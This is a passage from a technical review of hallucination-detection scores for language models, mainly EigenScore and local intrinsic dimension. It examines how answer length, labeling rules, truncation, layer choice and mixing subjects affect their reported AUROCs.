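Two scores can have the same AUROC and still detect different errors, so this table alone doesn't prove that EigenScore measures length. The correlations are stronger evidence because they compare the scores directly. One could also test whether EigenScore and length together detect errors better than length alone.

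The correlations probably arise because a model rarely repeats a long answer word for word. If two samples that have matched so far have a 95% chance of matching at the next word, two-word answers will be identical 90% of the time, but twenty-word answers only 36% of the time. EigenScore rises with the number of differently worded answers, so it should be higher for long answers even when the model is equally sure of the facts. This explanation is an inference, because Janiak and colleagues didn't count the different wordings. Once all ten answers differ, the count can't rise further, so any remaining effect of length would have to come from how far apart the hidden states are.

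### The original papers' checks with other labels

Because the choice of correctness labels matters, Chen and colleagues tried several. Under exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference, EigenScore reached 0.830 on CoQA, 0.839 on SQuAD and 0.801 on Natural Questions with LLaMA-7B. All three scores are higher than in the main results and beat lexical similarity by 0.043 to 0.070. On TriviaQA, EigenScore reached 0.824, again slightly below length-normalised entropy, which reached 0.834.

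They also varied the cut-offs for LLaMA-7B on CoQA.

| Score | ROUGE-L 0.3 | ROUGE-L 0.5 | ROUGE-L 0.7 | Similarity 0.7 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.674 | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.652 | 0.656 | 0.687 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.758 | 0.778 | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| EigenScore | 0.764 | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

EigenScore has the highest AUROC in every column, so its lead doesn't depend on a single cut-off. Chen and colleagues conclude that detection works better when answers are marked more strictly. However, a stricter ROUGE-L cut-off also rejects more correct answers for being long, and exact match rejects any correct answer with an extra word. EigenScore's AUROC rose as the rule got stricter, as it should if EigenScore were benefiting from a bias against long answers. At the ROUGE-L cut-off most tolerant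 of length, its lead over lexical similarity was only 0.006.

Yin and colleagues ran a more useful check for LID by also labeling answers by meaning, using an entailment model to decide whether the reference answer implies the model's answer. With Llama-2-7B and zero-shot prompts, LID-GeoMLE scored 0.735 on CoQA and 0.781 on TriviaQA under this rule, compared with 0.767 and 0.771 under the usual ROUGE-L rule. LID still scored higher than semantic entropy, which reached 0.666 and 0.715 with the entailment labels.

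Requiring the reference to entail the answer can still penalise long answers. The reference "1813" doesn't imply that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, so a strict entailment model could reject a longer answer that adds this fact.

A better defence of both original papers is that their models gave short answers, because they were base models, which tend to continue a question-and-answer format with a brief phrase. Most of the LLaMA-7B answers that Chen and colleagues print are one to four words long, so few correct answers would be more than three times as long as the reference. The accuracy measured with ROUGE also looks reasonable. It was 66% for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, which Yin and colleagues say roughly matches publicly reported performance. By contrast, the TriviaQA accuracy of instruction-tuned Mistral with zero-shot prompts was 29.0% according to ROUGE and 64.8% according to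 the judge.

Answer length is likely to predict errors less well when all the answers are short. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 overall but only 0.449 on targeted questions, where the answers were uniformly short.

But the defence is weaker for EigenScore, whose largest leads in 2024 were on CoQA and SQuAD, the two sets with longer answers.

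### Limits of the 2025 study

Janiak and colleagues used only one judge, and its errors may have lowered EigenScore's AUROC. In the human comparison, 24 of the 91 answers that the judge marked wrong were right. If its errors were that common throughout and unrelated to EigenScore, the true AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open would be about 0.74 instead of 0.669. The human sample overrepresented disputed answers, so this correction is probably too large, and even 0.74 is far below 0.873. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that comparisons between detectors were stable when the judge changed, so the choice of judge may not matter much for such comparisons.

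Counting refusals as hallucinations affects some results more than others. With five-shot prompts, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, so refusals make up about 27% of its answers labeled hallucinations on each set. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while the other answers are often a word or two, so counting refusals as errors probably makes length look like a better detector than it is. Refusals can't explain the zero-shot results for Mistral, which refused only 72 of the NQ-Open questions.

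The study covers two instruction-tuned models of similar size. It uses SQuAD questions without their passages, so it doesn't repeat the reading tasks on which EigenScore had its clearest advantage in 2024. Its temperature of 1 is twice the original setting, though still within the range Chen and colleagues recommend. It didn't test LID, so it's still unknown how much LID's AUROC would change with an LLM judge and instruction-tuned models.

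### Controlling for length

If wrong answers are longer and also have higher EigenScores, we should expect some correlation between EigenScore and length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) separates the effects of correctness and length for another score, the model's confidence at the first token of its answer. That score's correlations with length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. Controlling for correctness shrank them to between −0.02 and −0.04 on the PopQA question set, but they remained as large as −0.18 on TriviaQA.

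The same correction would probably make little difference for EigenScore. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, AUROCs near 0.7 for both EigenScore and length correspond to correlations of about 0.3 with correctness. Controlling for correctness would then lower the correlation between EigenScore and length for Mistral only from 0.89 to about 0.88. EigenScore must therefore rise with length among both right and wrong answers, so the correlation does not arise only because wrong answers are longer.

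Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, propose a way to remove the effect of answer length. They fit a line that predicts a detector's score from the answer's length, then use the difference between the actual and predicted scores instead of the original score. This improved results on translation, summarisation and question answering, even for scores already meant to be normalised for length. The method could discard useful information where length does indicate an error, but in their tests the benefit was larger.

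Another approach is to compare only answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches right and wrong answers within narrow ranges of length, which lowers the AUROC of length alone to between 0.500 and 0.530. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four equal groups by length. Its detector, which uses a model's internal states, had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in every group. The AUROC was 0.865 for answers of 292 characters or more, but there were only 31 of these. Internal states can therefore contain information about errors that length doesn't, although these results don't show that EigenScore captures it.

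Not every uncertainty score varies with answer length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* examines a dataset in which one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest fifth. It finds no recurring link between length and the scores it tests. *Generation Space Size* (2025) also finds no consistent correlation between a version of EigenScore and prompt length, but this result doesn't show how answer length affects the score.

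LID doesn't compare repeated answers, so differences in wording between samples can't raise it, but answer length could still affect it. If most answers in the reference set are a word or two long, the hidden state at the end of a full sentence may lie far from all of them, which tends to raise LID. A correct but wordy answer could then be mistaken for a hallucination. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length, using only neighbours of that length, would show how much of LID's performance depends on length.

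## Results on newer models, other layers and mixed subjects

Neither original paper compares EigenScore with local intrinsic dimension (LID), but *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) does. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both scores did little better than guessing. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, EigenScore did reasonably well and LID did not.

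### Both scores on the same answers

The questions came from CoQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, a newer dataset that supplies a passage with each question. For each question, the model generated ten samples at a temperature of 1 and one answer at 0.1, all limited to 30 tokens. An LLM judge graded the single answer unless it matched the reference exactly. As in the original papers, EigenScore used the middle layer, and LID used the layer after the one with the highest LID. The table gives AUROC.

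| Model | Method | CoQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PsiLoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | LID | 0.506 | 0.528 | 0.517 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 0.530 |
| Llama | EigenScore | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.550 |
| Llama | Lexical similarity | 0.678 | 0.599 | 0.729 | 0.684 | 0.408 | 0.620 |
| Llama | Trained probe | 0.671 | 0.638 | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.786 | 0.725 |
| Mistral | LID | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.552 | 0.497 | 0.645 | 0.558 |
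| Mistral | EigenScore | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.659 | 0.727 | 0.725 | 0.714 |
| Mistral | Lexical similarity | 0.707 | 0.717 | 0.695 | 0.755 | 0.578 | 0.690 |
| Mistral | Trained probe | 0.847 | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.903 | 0.853 |

LID's result on TriviaQA is the most surprising. Yin and colleagues reported 0.771 and 0.775 on that set with two Llama-2 models, but Wang and colleagues got 0.499 and 0.497. The models, prompts and marking all changed between the two studies, so it's hard to say what caused the drop. Wang and colleagues also don't state which estimator or how many neighbours they used, and the number of neighbours made a large difference in the original tests. They thank Fan Yin, the first author of the LID paper, for discussions, so a coding mistake seems less likely than usual.

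### When the model keeps writing

Part of the trouble with Llama is that it often doesn't stop after answering. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, it named the Ozark Mountains, repeated this in a full sentence, and ran out of tokens while repeating it again. The last token was "of", so a detector that uses the last token's hidden state scores the answer from a preposition in the middle of a redundant sentence. In another case, when asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" and concluded with "yes". Mistral usually stopped after one sentence.

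Wang and colleagues therefore cut every answer, including the samples, at the end of its first sentence. A few text rules find the first full stop that isn't part of an abbreviation, a decimal number or someone's initials, so the step needs no labels and no second model. These are the averages over the five question sets:

| Method | Llama, full answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, full answer | Mistral, first sentence |
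|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.620 | 0.819 | 0.690 | 0.739 |
| Trained probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

EigenScore gained 0.226 with Llama, more than any other method in the table, and 0.026 with Mistral. LID gained 0.054 and 0.005.

The size of EigenScore's gain makes sense if the score is close to a count of different wordings. Ten samples that begin with the same correct name and then ramble in ten different ways are ten different strings, so the score is high although the model never wavered. If this happens on most questions, the score can't rank them. Cutting the answers brings the repeats back. (Some of the gain may come from the labels instead. If the judge marked the shortened answers afresh, it no longer had to deal with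 answers that contradict themselves.)

Rambling probably also explains a conflict between two studies of the same model. On TriviaQA, with an LLM judge and no examples in the prompt, EigenScore's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.734 in the tests by Janiak and colleagues and 0.588 here. Both studies used the same temperatures and number of samples. Cutting off the rambling raised the 0.588 to 0.809 on the same model and questions. That change of 0.221 is larger than the 0.146 gap between the studies. Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge had changed the result on these questions by only 0.018.

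The results for semantic entropy fit the same explanation. The average for Llama was 0.760 in the earlier study. In the newer study it was 0.531 before the cut and 0.749 after it, though the question sets were partly different. The explanation is still an inference, because the studies also differ in their prompts, code and treatment of refusals. The newer study doesn't always put EigenScore at a disadvantage. With Mistral, EigenScore scored 0.727 on full TriviaQA answers, compared with 0.652 in the earlier study.

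Once the answers are cut, EigenScore looks respectable but not special. With Llama, lexical similarity outperformed it on all five question sets, by 0.012 to 0.065, and with Mistral the two were level on average. Lexical similarity needs only the text of the answers. (Wang and colleagues describe it as overlap with "the reference", which would be an unfair advantage if they meant the correct answer. But they also describe applying it to the sampled answers, so they probably used the ordinary version.)

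LID was also close to chance with Mistral and with shortened answers, so rambling doesn't explain its weakness. The choice of layer may partly explain it, because Wang and colleagues found that LID and EigenScore both had a much lower AUROC at the chosen layer than at the best layer.

A more basic problem may be that right and wrong answers can move apart without a change in intrinsic dimension, a difference that a probe can use but LID may miss. Cutting the answers made right and wrong ones easier to separate but hardly changed the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at the selected layers. On TriviaQA the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart, rose from 0.006 to 0.101. This evidence is only suggestive, because the dimension was measured over the whole dataset, while LID measures it in the neighbourhood around one answer.

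### Choosing a layer by its first peak

The trained probes in these tables are small neural networks that use the last token's hidden state at one layer. Wang and colleagues choose that layer with a rule called FEPoID (first effective peak of intrinsic dimension). The program uses TwoNN to estimate one dimension for all the answers at each layer, then lists the peaks, which are layers with a higher dimension than the layers on either side. It rejects a peak at layer ℓ if the dimension rises at every step from layer ℓ + 1 to layer ℓ + w and ends up higher than at layer ℓ. It picks the first peak that it doesn't reject, or the earliest peak overall if it rejects them all. The look-ahead, w, was three layers for the smallest model and seven for the others.

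Suppose a twelve-layer model has dimensions of 6, 8, 7, 9, 11, 13, 12, 11, 10, 12, 15 and 14, and the look-ahead is three layers. The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. The program rejects layer 2 because the dimension is higher three layers later, at 11 compared with 8. It picks layer 6 because the dimension falls from 13 to 10 over the next three layers. If total LID followed the same curve, the original LID rule would add one to the layer with the highest peak, layer 11, and choose layer 12, the last in the model.

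The highest peak is often the later one, which may mostly reflect wording, and choosing it can lower a probe's AUROC considerably. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a probe at the layer with the highest dimension had an AUROC of 0.618, compared with 0.814 at the first peak. With Mistral on HotpotQA, the figures were 0.699 and 0.798. On CoQA, choosing the highest peak and choosing the first gave the same result for four of the five models. LID may have failed partly because it also uses the layer with the highest value, but the published tables don't include LID at the first-peak layer.

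The evidence that the first peak marks a layer rich in meaning is weak. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers at the selected layer and at the three layers on each side of it. All seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984 at sorting news stories by topic. The selected layer did best at spotting sentences in which a random word had replaced a noun or verb, but by less than 0.003. The comparisons were not designed to include the later peak, although the explanation is about how the two peaks differ.

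The first-peak rule's practical advantage for probes is also modest. Training a probe requires labels, and the same labels can be used to train one at every layer and keep the layer with the lowest error on held-out answers. This search gave an average of 0.725 for Llama and 0.846 for Mistral, compared with 0.725 and 0.853 for the first-peak rule, and took about 30 seconds instead of 10. The rule would be more useful for methods such as LID, where there are no labels for checking the choice of layer.

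### What the probes owe to their labels

The probes outperformed both scores by a wide margin, but they had the large advantage of labelled answers from the same question set as the test, while EigenScore and LID used no labels. For each set, Wang and colleagues trained the probes on 9,000 labelled answers and used another 1,000 for validation.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* that the match between training and test questions matters a great deal. Their trained detector, SIVR, uses a log-determinant, as EigenScore does, but it measures how far one token's hidden states spread across the model's layers. For every token, SIVR combines this spread with the amount the hidden state changes direction, the entropy of the next-token probabilities and a compressed copy of the hidden states. A small transformer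 learns which sequences of these values are associated with errors.

Srey and colleagues trained detectors on one question set and tested them on others, using Ministral-8B and tasks that ranged from trivia to medicine and mathematics. They didn't test EigenScore or LID. When a detector was trained on hidden states alone, its score fell by 0.217 on average, to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. When a detector was trained on only the three summary numbers, its score fell by 0.122, to 0.606. The full SIVR ended at 0.587. Tan and colleagues had found a much smaller drop for their probes, from 0.81 to 0.75, probably because both of their question sets consist of short factual questions.

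In the original tests, LID's AUROC fell by only 0.011 on average when its neighbours came from another dataset. That stability would be a good reason to prefer LID to a probe for unfamiliar questions if its AUROC on newer models were higher.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests more cleanly what labels add. One of its baselines is the attention score, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed alongside the hidden score. It is the sum of the log-determinants of the attention weights within one answer, one from each of the model's attention heads (components that each compute their own set of weights). With Llama-3.1-8B and an LLM judge, its AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.589 on six question sets. When Binkowski and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression on the separate log-determinants, using labelled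 answers, AUROC rose to between 0.748 and 0.842.

The log-determinants evidently contained information about errors, but adding them with equal weights lost most of it, perhaps because some heads' values rise with errors while others fall. EigenScore and LID also reduce many measurements to one number by a fixed formula, so they may lose information similarly.

### EigenScore as a baseline for other methods

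Many of the other recent results for EigenScore come from researchers who propose a competing method and so have less reason to get the best results from it. In the effective-rank paper by Wang and colleagues (a different group, at Peking University), for example, EigenScore averaged 0.762 with Llama-2-7B-chat, 0.752 with Llama-2-13B-chat and 0.771 with Mistral-7B over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ. The paper's own score was higher by less than 0.006 each time, and semantic entropy was within 0.004 of EigenScore. EigenScore did best on BioASQ, with 0.822 to 0.851.

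These averages may be too high, because the answers were judged by ROUGE-L and two of the three models are chat models, which tend to give longer answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports drops of 30.6% and 36.4% for a score based on effective rank when an LLM judge replaced ROUGE.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.753, 0.831 and 0.810 for EigenScore with Llama models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method, a trained detector that tracks the eigenvalues of hidden states as the model generates an answer, scored 0.842, 0.861 and 0.894. The paper uses an unusual definition of hallucination. The researchers gave the model a passage with either its matching question or an unrelated question written by another model, and counted answers to the unrelated questions as hallucinations. The results therefore show that EigenScore can often detect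 when a passage doesn't fit the question, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

EigenScore did not improve steadily with model size in two studies, although Chen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a more powerful model makes better detection possible. In one study, it did slightly worse with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than with the 7-billion one. In the other, by Ettori and colleagues, it did slightly worse with the 7-billion-parameter model than with the 3-billion one.

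In OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, EigenScore averaged 0.609 for one model across tasks including questions, summaries, mathematics and code. It scored 0.742 on TriviaQA and 0.729 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 0.545 on XSum, a set of news summaries, and 0.534 on TruthfulQA. On two sets of programming problems, it scored 0.731 and 0.526. Because the benchmark's version of EigenScore differs from the original method, these results are weak evidence of how the original would perform on the same tasks.

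### Reasoning models, long answers and larger models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) tests EigenScore on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On questions from HaluEval and PopQA, EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.628 to 0.798. Prompts that asked for explicit reasoning raised its AUROC in eight of nine comparisons with a plain prompt. The same prompts lowered the AUROC of one version of SelfCheckGPT in all nine, though SelfCheckGPT still did better than EigenScore on PopQA. These results are fairly encouraging for EigenScore, but they come from one small model.

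Semantic entropy, which also depends on disagreement among samples, has done worse on reasoning models. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports semantic entropy scores between 0.519 and 0.565 on five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, it scored 0.698 when the model answered directly and 0.769 when it reasoned first, so step-by-step text alone doesn't explain the poor results. Those results may not carry over to EigenScore.

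Srey and colleagues included tasks where the model had to explain its reasoning before answering. With Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy fell from 0.844 on TriviaQA, where the prompt asked for only the answer, to 0.663 on mathematics problems and 0.478 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The tasks differed in question type as well as answer length, so length may not be the cause.

EigenScore has another problem with long answers. Ten explanations will almost never match word for word, even if they all end with the same choice, so the number of distinct wordings, which seems to drive the score on short answers, would no longer help. The score might still work, because the last token of an explanation may mostly reflect its conclusion.

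None of the EigenScore or LID results described above comes from a model known to have more than 13 billion parameters, although *HalluGuard* (2026) evaluates its own detector on nine models, including Llama-2-70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. LID has been tested less than EigenScore. The effective-rank study, *EigenTrack* and the reasoning-prompt study all omit it, so there is no LID result on a reasoning model to compare with EigenScore's. LID's main test on newer models used answers of at most 30 tokens.

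### Which faults a single-answer statistic detects

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote the responses themselves so that they could separate the kinds of fault a score might respond to, which right-or-wrong labels don't distinguish. They tested three statistics that need only one response: the hidden score, the attention score and matrix entropy, which is the entropy of the eigenvalues of the hidden score's matrix, scaled to sum to 1. They didn't test EigenScore or LID.

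The researchers started with 550 questions that had numerical answers. 400 were multiplications such as 46 × 53, 70 asked for the year of a historical event, and 80 asked how often a word appeared in a list. Each correct response was a sentence that repeated the question and gave the number. The researchers then introduced one type of fault at a time into the responses, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct process the text, and recorded its hidden states. The table gives AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects mixed in nearly equal numbers.

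| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Not" inserted before the number | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Prompt on a different subject from the response | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four repetitions, the first three with wrong numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut off after 70% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Every figure comes from whichever of the 32 layers gave the highest AUROC, so a user without labels should expect somewhat less.

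The hidden score detects irrelevant responses well but wrong numbers hardly at all. It almost always ranks the contradictory repetitions as better than correct responses (AUROC 0.03), probably because each repeated sentence adds hidden states close to those of the previous sentence, which lowers the average logarithm of the eigenvalues. Reversing the score would catch the repetitions but treat irrelevant responses as good. Matrix entropy has nearly the opposite pattern, although it uses the same eigenvalues.

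Single-answer statistics have also done poorly on answers that models wrote themselves. In one test in *D-Score*, which proposes a rival statistic, the hidden score reached 0.55 with Llama-3-8B and was close to chance with Vicuna-7B. The Peking University group computed effective rank within a single answer, across neighbouring layers, and got an AUROC of about 0.57. They then returned to comparing several samples.

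### Why mixing subjects lowers AUROC

On wrong numbers, the hidden score reached 0.92 for multiplication, 0.69 for history and 0.53 for counting. With the subjects mixed, it fell to 0.57, well below their average, because the subject affects the score much more than the error does.

Suppose a right answer scores 5.0 and a wrong answer 5.2 in mathematics, while in history a right answer scores 6.0 and a wrong answer 6.2. Within each subject, the wrong answer scores higher, so AUROC is 1. When the subjects are mixed, the wrong mathematics answer scores below the right history answer. Only three of the four pairs of right and wrong answers are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75.

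If there are k subjects of equal size, a share 1/k of the pairs comes from a single subject. If the subject alone decides the order of the other pairs, half of them come out right by luck. This gives

mixed AUROC = (1/k) × (average AUROC within subjects) + (1 − 1/k) × 0.5

For the hidden score, the average within subjects is 0.713, and the formula gives 0.57, which matches the published figure. It gives 0.56 for matrix entropy, which also matches, and 0.58 for the attention score, where the published figure is 0.60. The best layer was 30 or 31 for multiplication and mostly 14 to 16 for history, so the match is rougher than it looks. With ten subjects, even a detector that was perfect within each subject would fall to 0.55.

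### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats and colleagues correct for the subject by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They make six copies, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the number, and compute the statistic f for each one. The corrected score is

f* = (f − μ) / s

where μ is the average for the six copies and s is their standard deviation. Suppose a response has a hidden score of 7.0 and its copies have 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.3, 7.4 and 7.5. Then μ is 7.3, s is 0.13 and f* is −2.3. The response scores clearly lower than its neighbours, as a correct one should. A wrong response will usually look much like its altered copies, which are mostly wrong too. The subject hardly matters, because it shifts the response and its copies by about the same amount.

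With this correction, the hidden score's AUROC on the mixed set rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the smallest errors. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96, and the attention score reached 0.89.

The method requires more steps than the original statistic. A program has to find the exact answer within the response, a task Yeats and colleagues suggest giving to a second language model. It also has to produce plausible alternatives, which are easy to choose for a number but less obvious for "Clare Torry" or "the Holy Roman Emperor". The model then has to process six more versions of the text for every answer.

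The test also made some errors easier to detect. The smallest errors in the counting questions were off by exactly 1, so one of the six copies always contained the right answer. The same was true of about 60% of the history errors and a third of the multiplication errors. A correct copy lowers the average and makes the wrong response stand out more. This can't fully explain the 0.96, because the corrected score also separated much larger errors from correct responses, but it may have contributed.

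More importantly, the researchers chose the incorrect answers themselves instead of using errors the model produced. A model that can multiply 46 by 53 will probably assign a low probability to a random wrong product. When it makes its own mistake, it has assigned the wrong answer a high probability, so its hidden states may look much more like those for a right answer. The experiment didn't include repeated errors, which would be the hardest test of the correction.

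### What may carry over to EigenScore and LID

Mixing subjects could well affect both scores, because nearly all their published AUROCs come from one question set at a time. LID is clearly vulnerable, since right answers on CoQA had a higher average LID than wrong answers on TriviaQA in the original tests. EigenScore rises with answer length, so a subject that calls for full sentences will probably have higher scores than one that calls for names. The drop in AUROC would depend on the size of these differences between subjects relative to the difference between right and wrong answers. If the differences between subjects are relatively small, the formula above overestimates the drop.

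The correction could work for LID with little change. A program could alter the answer, have the model process each altered copy, and estimate the copies' LIDs from the same reference set. EigenScore is calculated from several answers to a question, so there is no single answer to alter. A simpler fix for either score, which needs no altered copies, would be to rank each question only against others on the same subject. But this would hide that a model makes more mistakes in some subjects than in others.

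The results on particular faults are less likely to carry over. The hidden score also covers the question, so a response on another subject adds variety to the cloud. EigenScore uses only last tokens, and it would give a low score to a misreading that the model repeated ten times. LID compares an answer with answers to other questions, so a reply to the wrong question might look normal. Cut-off responses are more likely to be a problem for both scores because a cut changes the last token. That change can greatly affect EigenScore, as it did with Llama's unfinished sentences.
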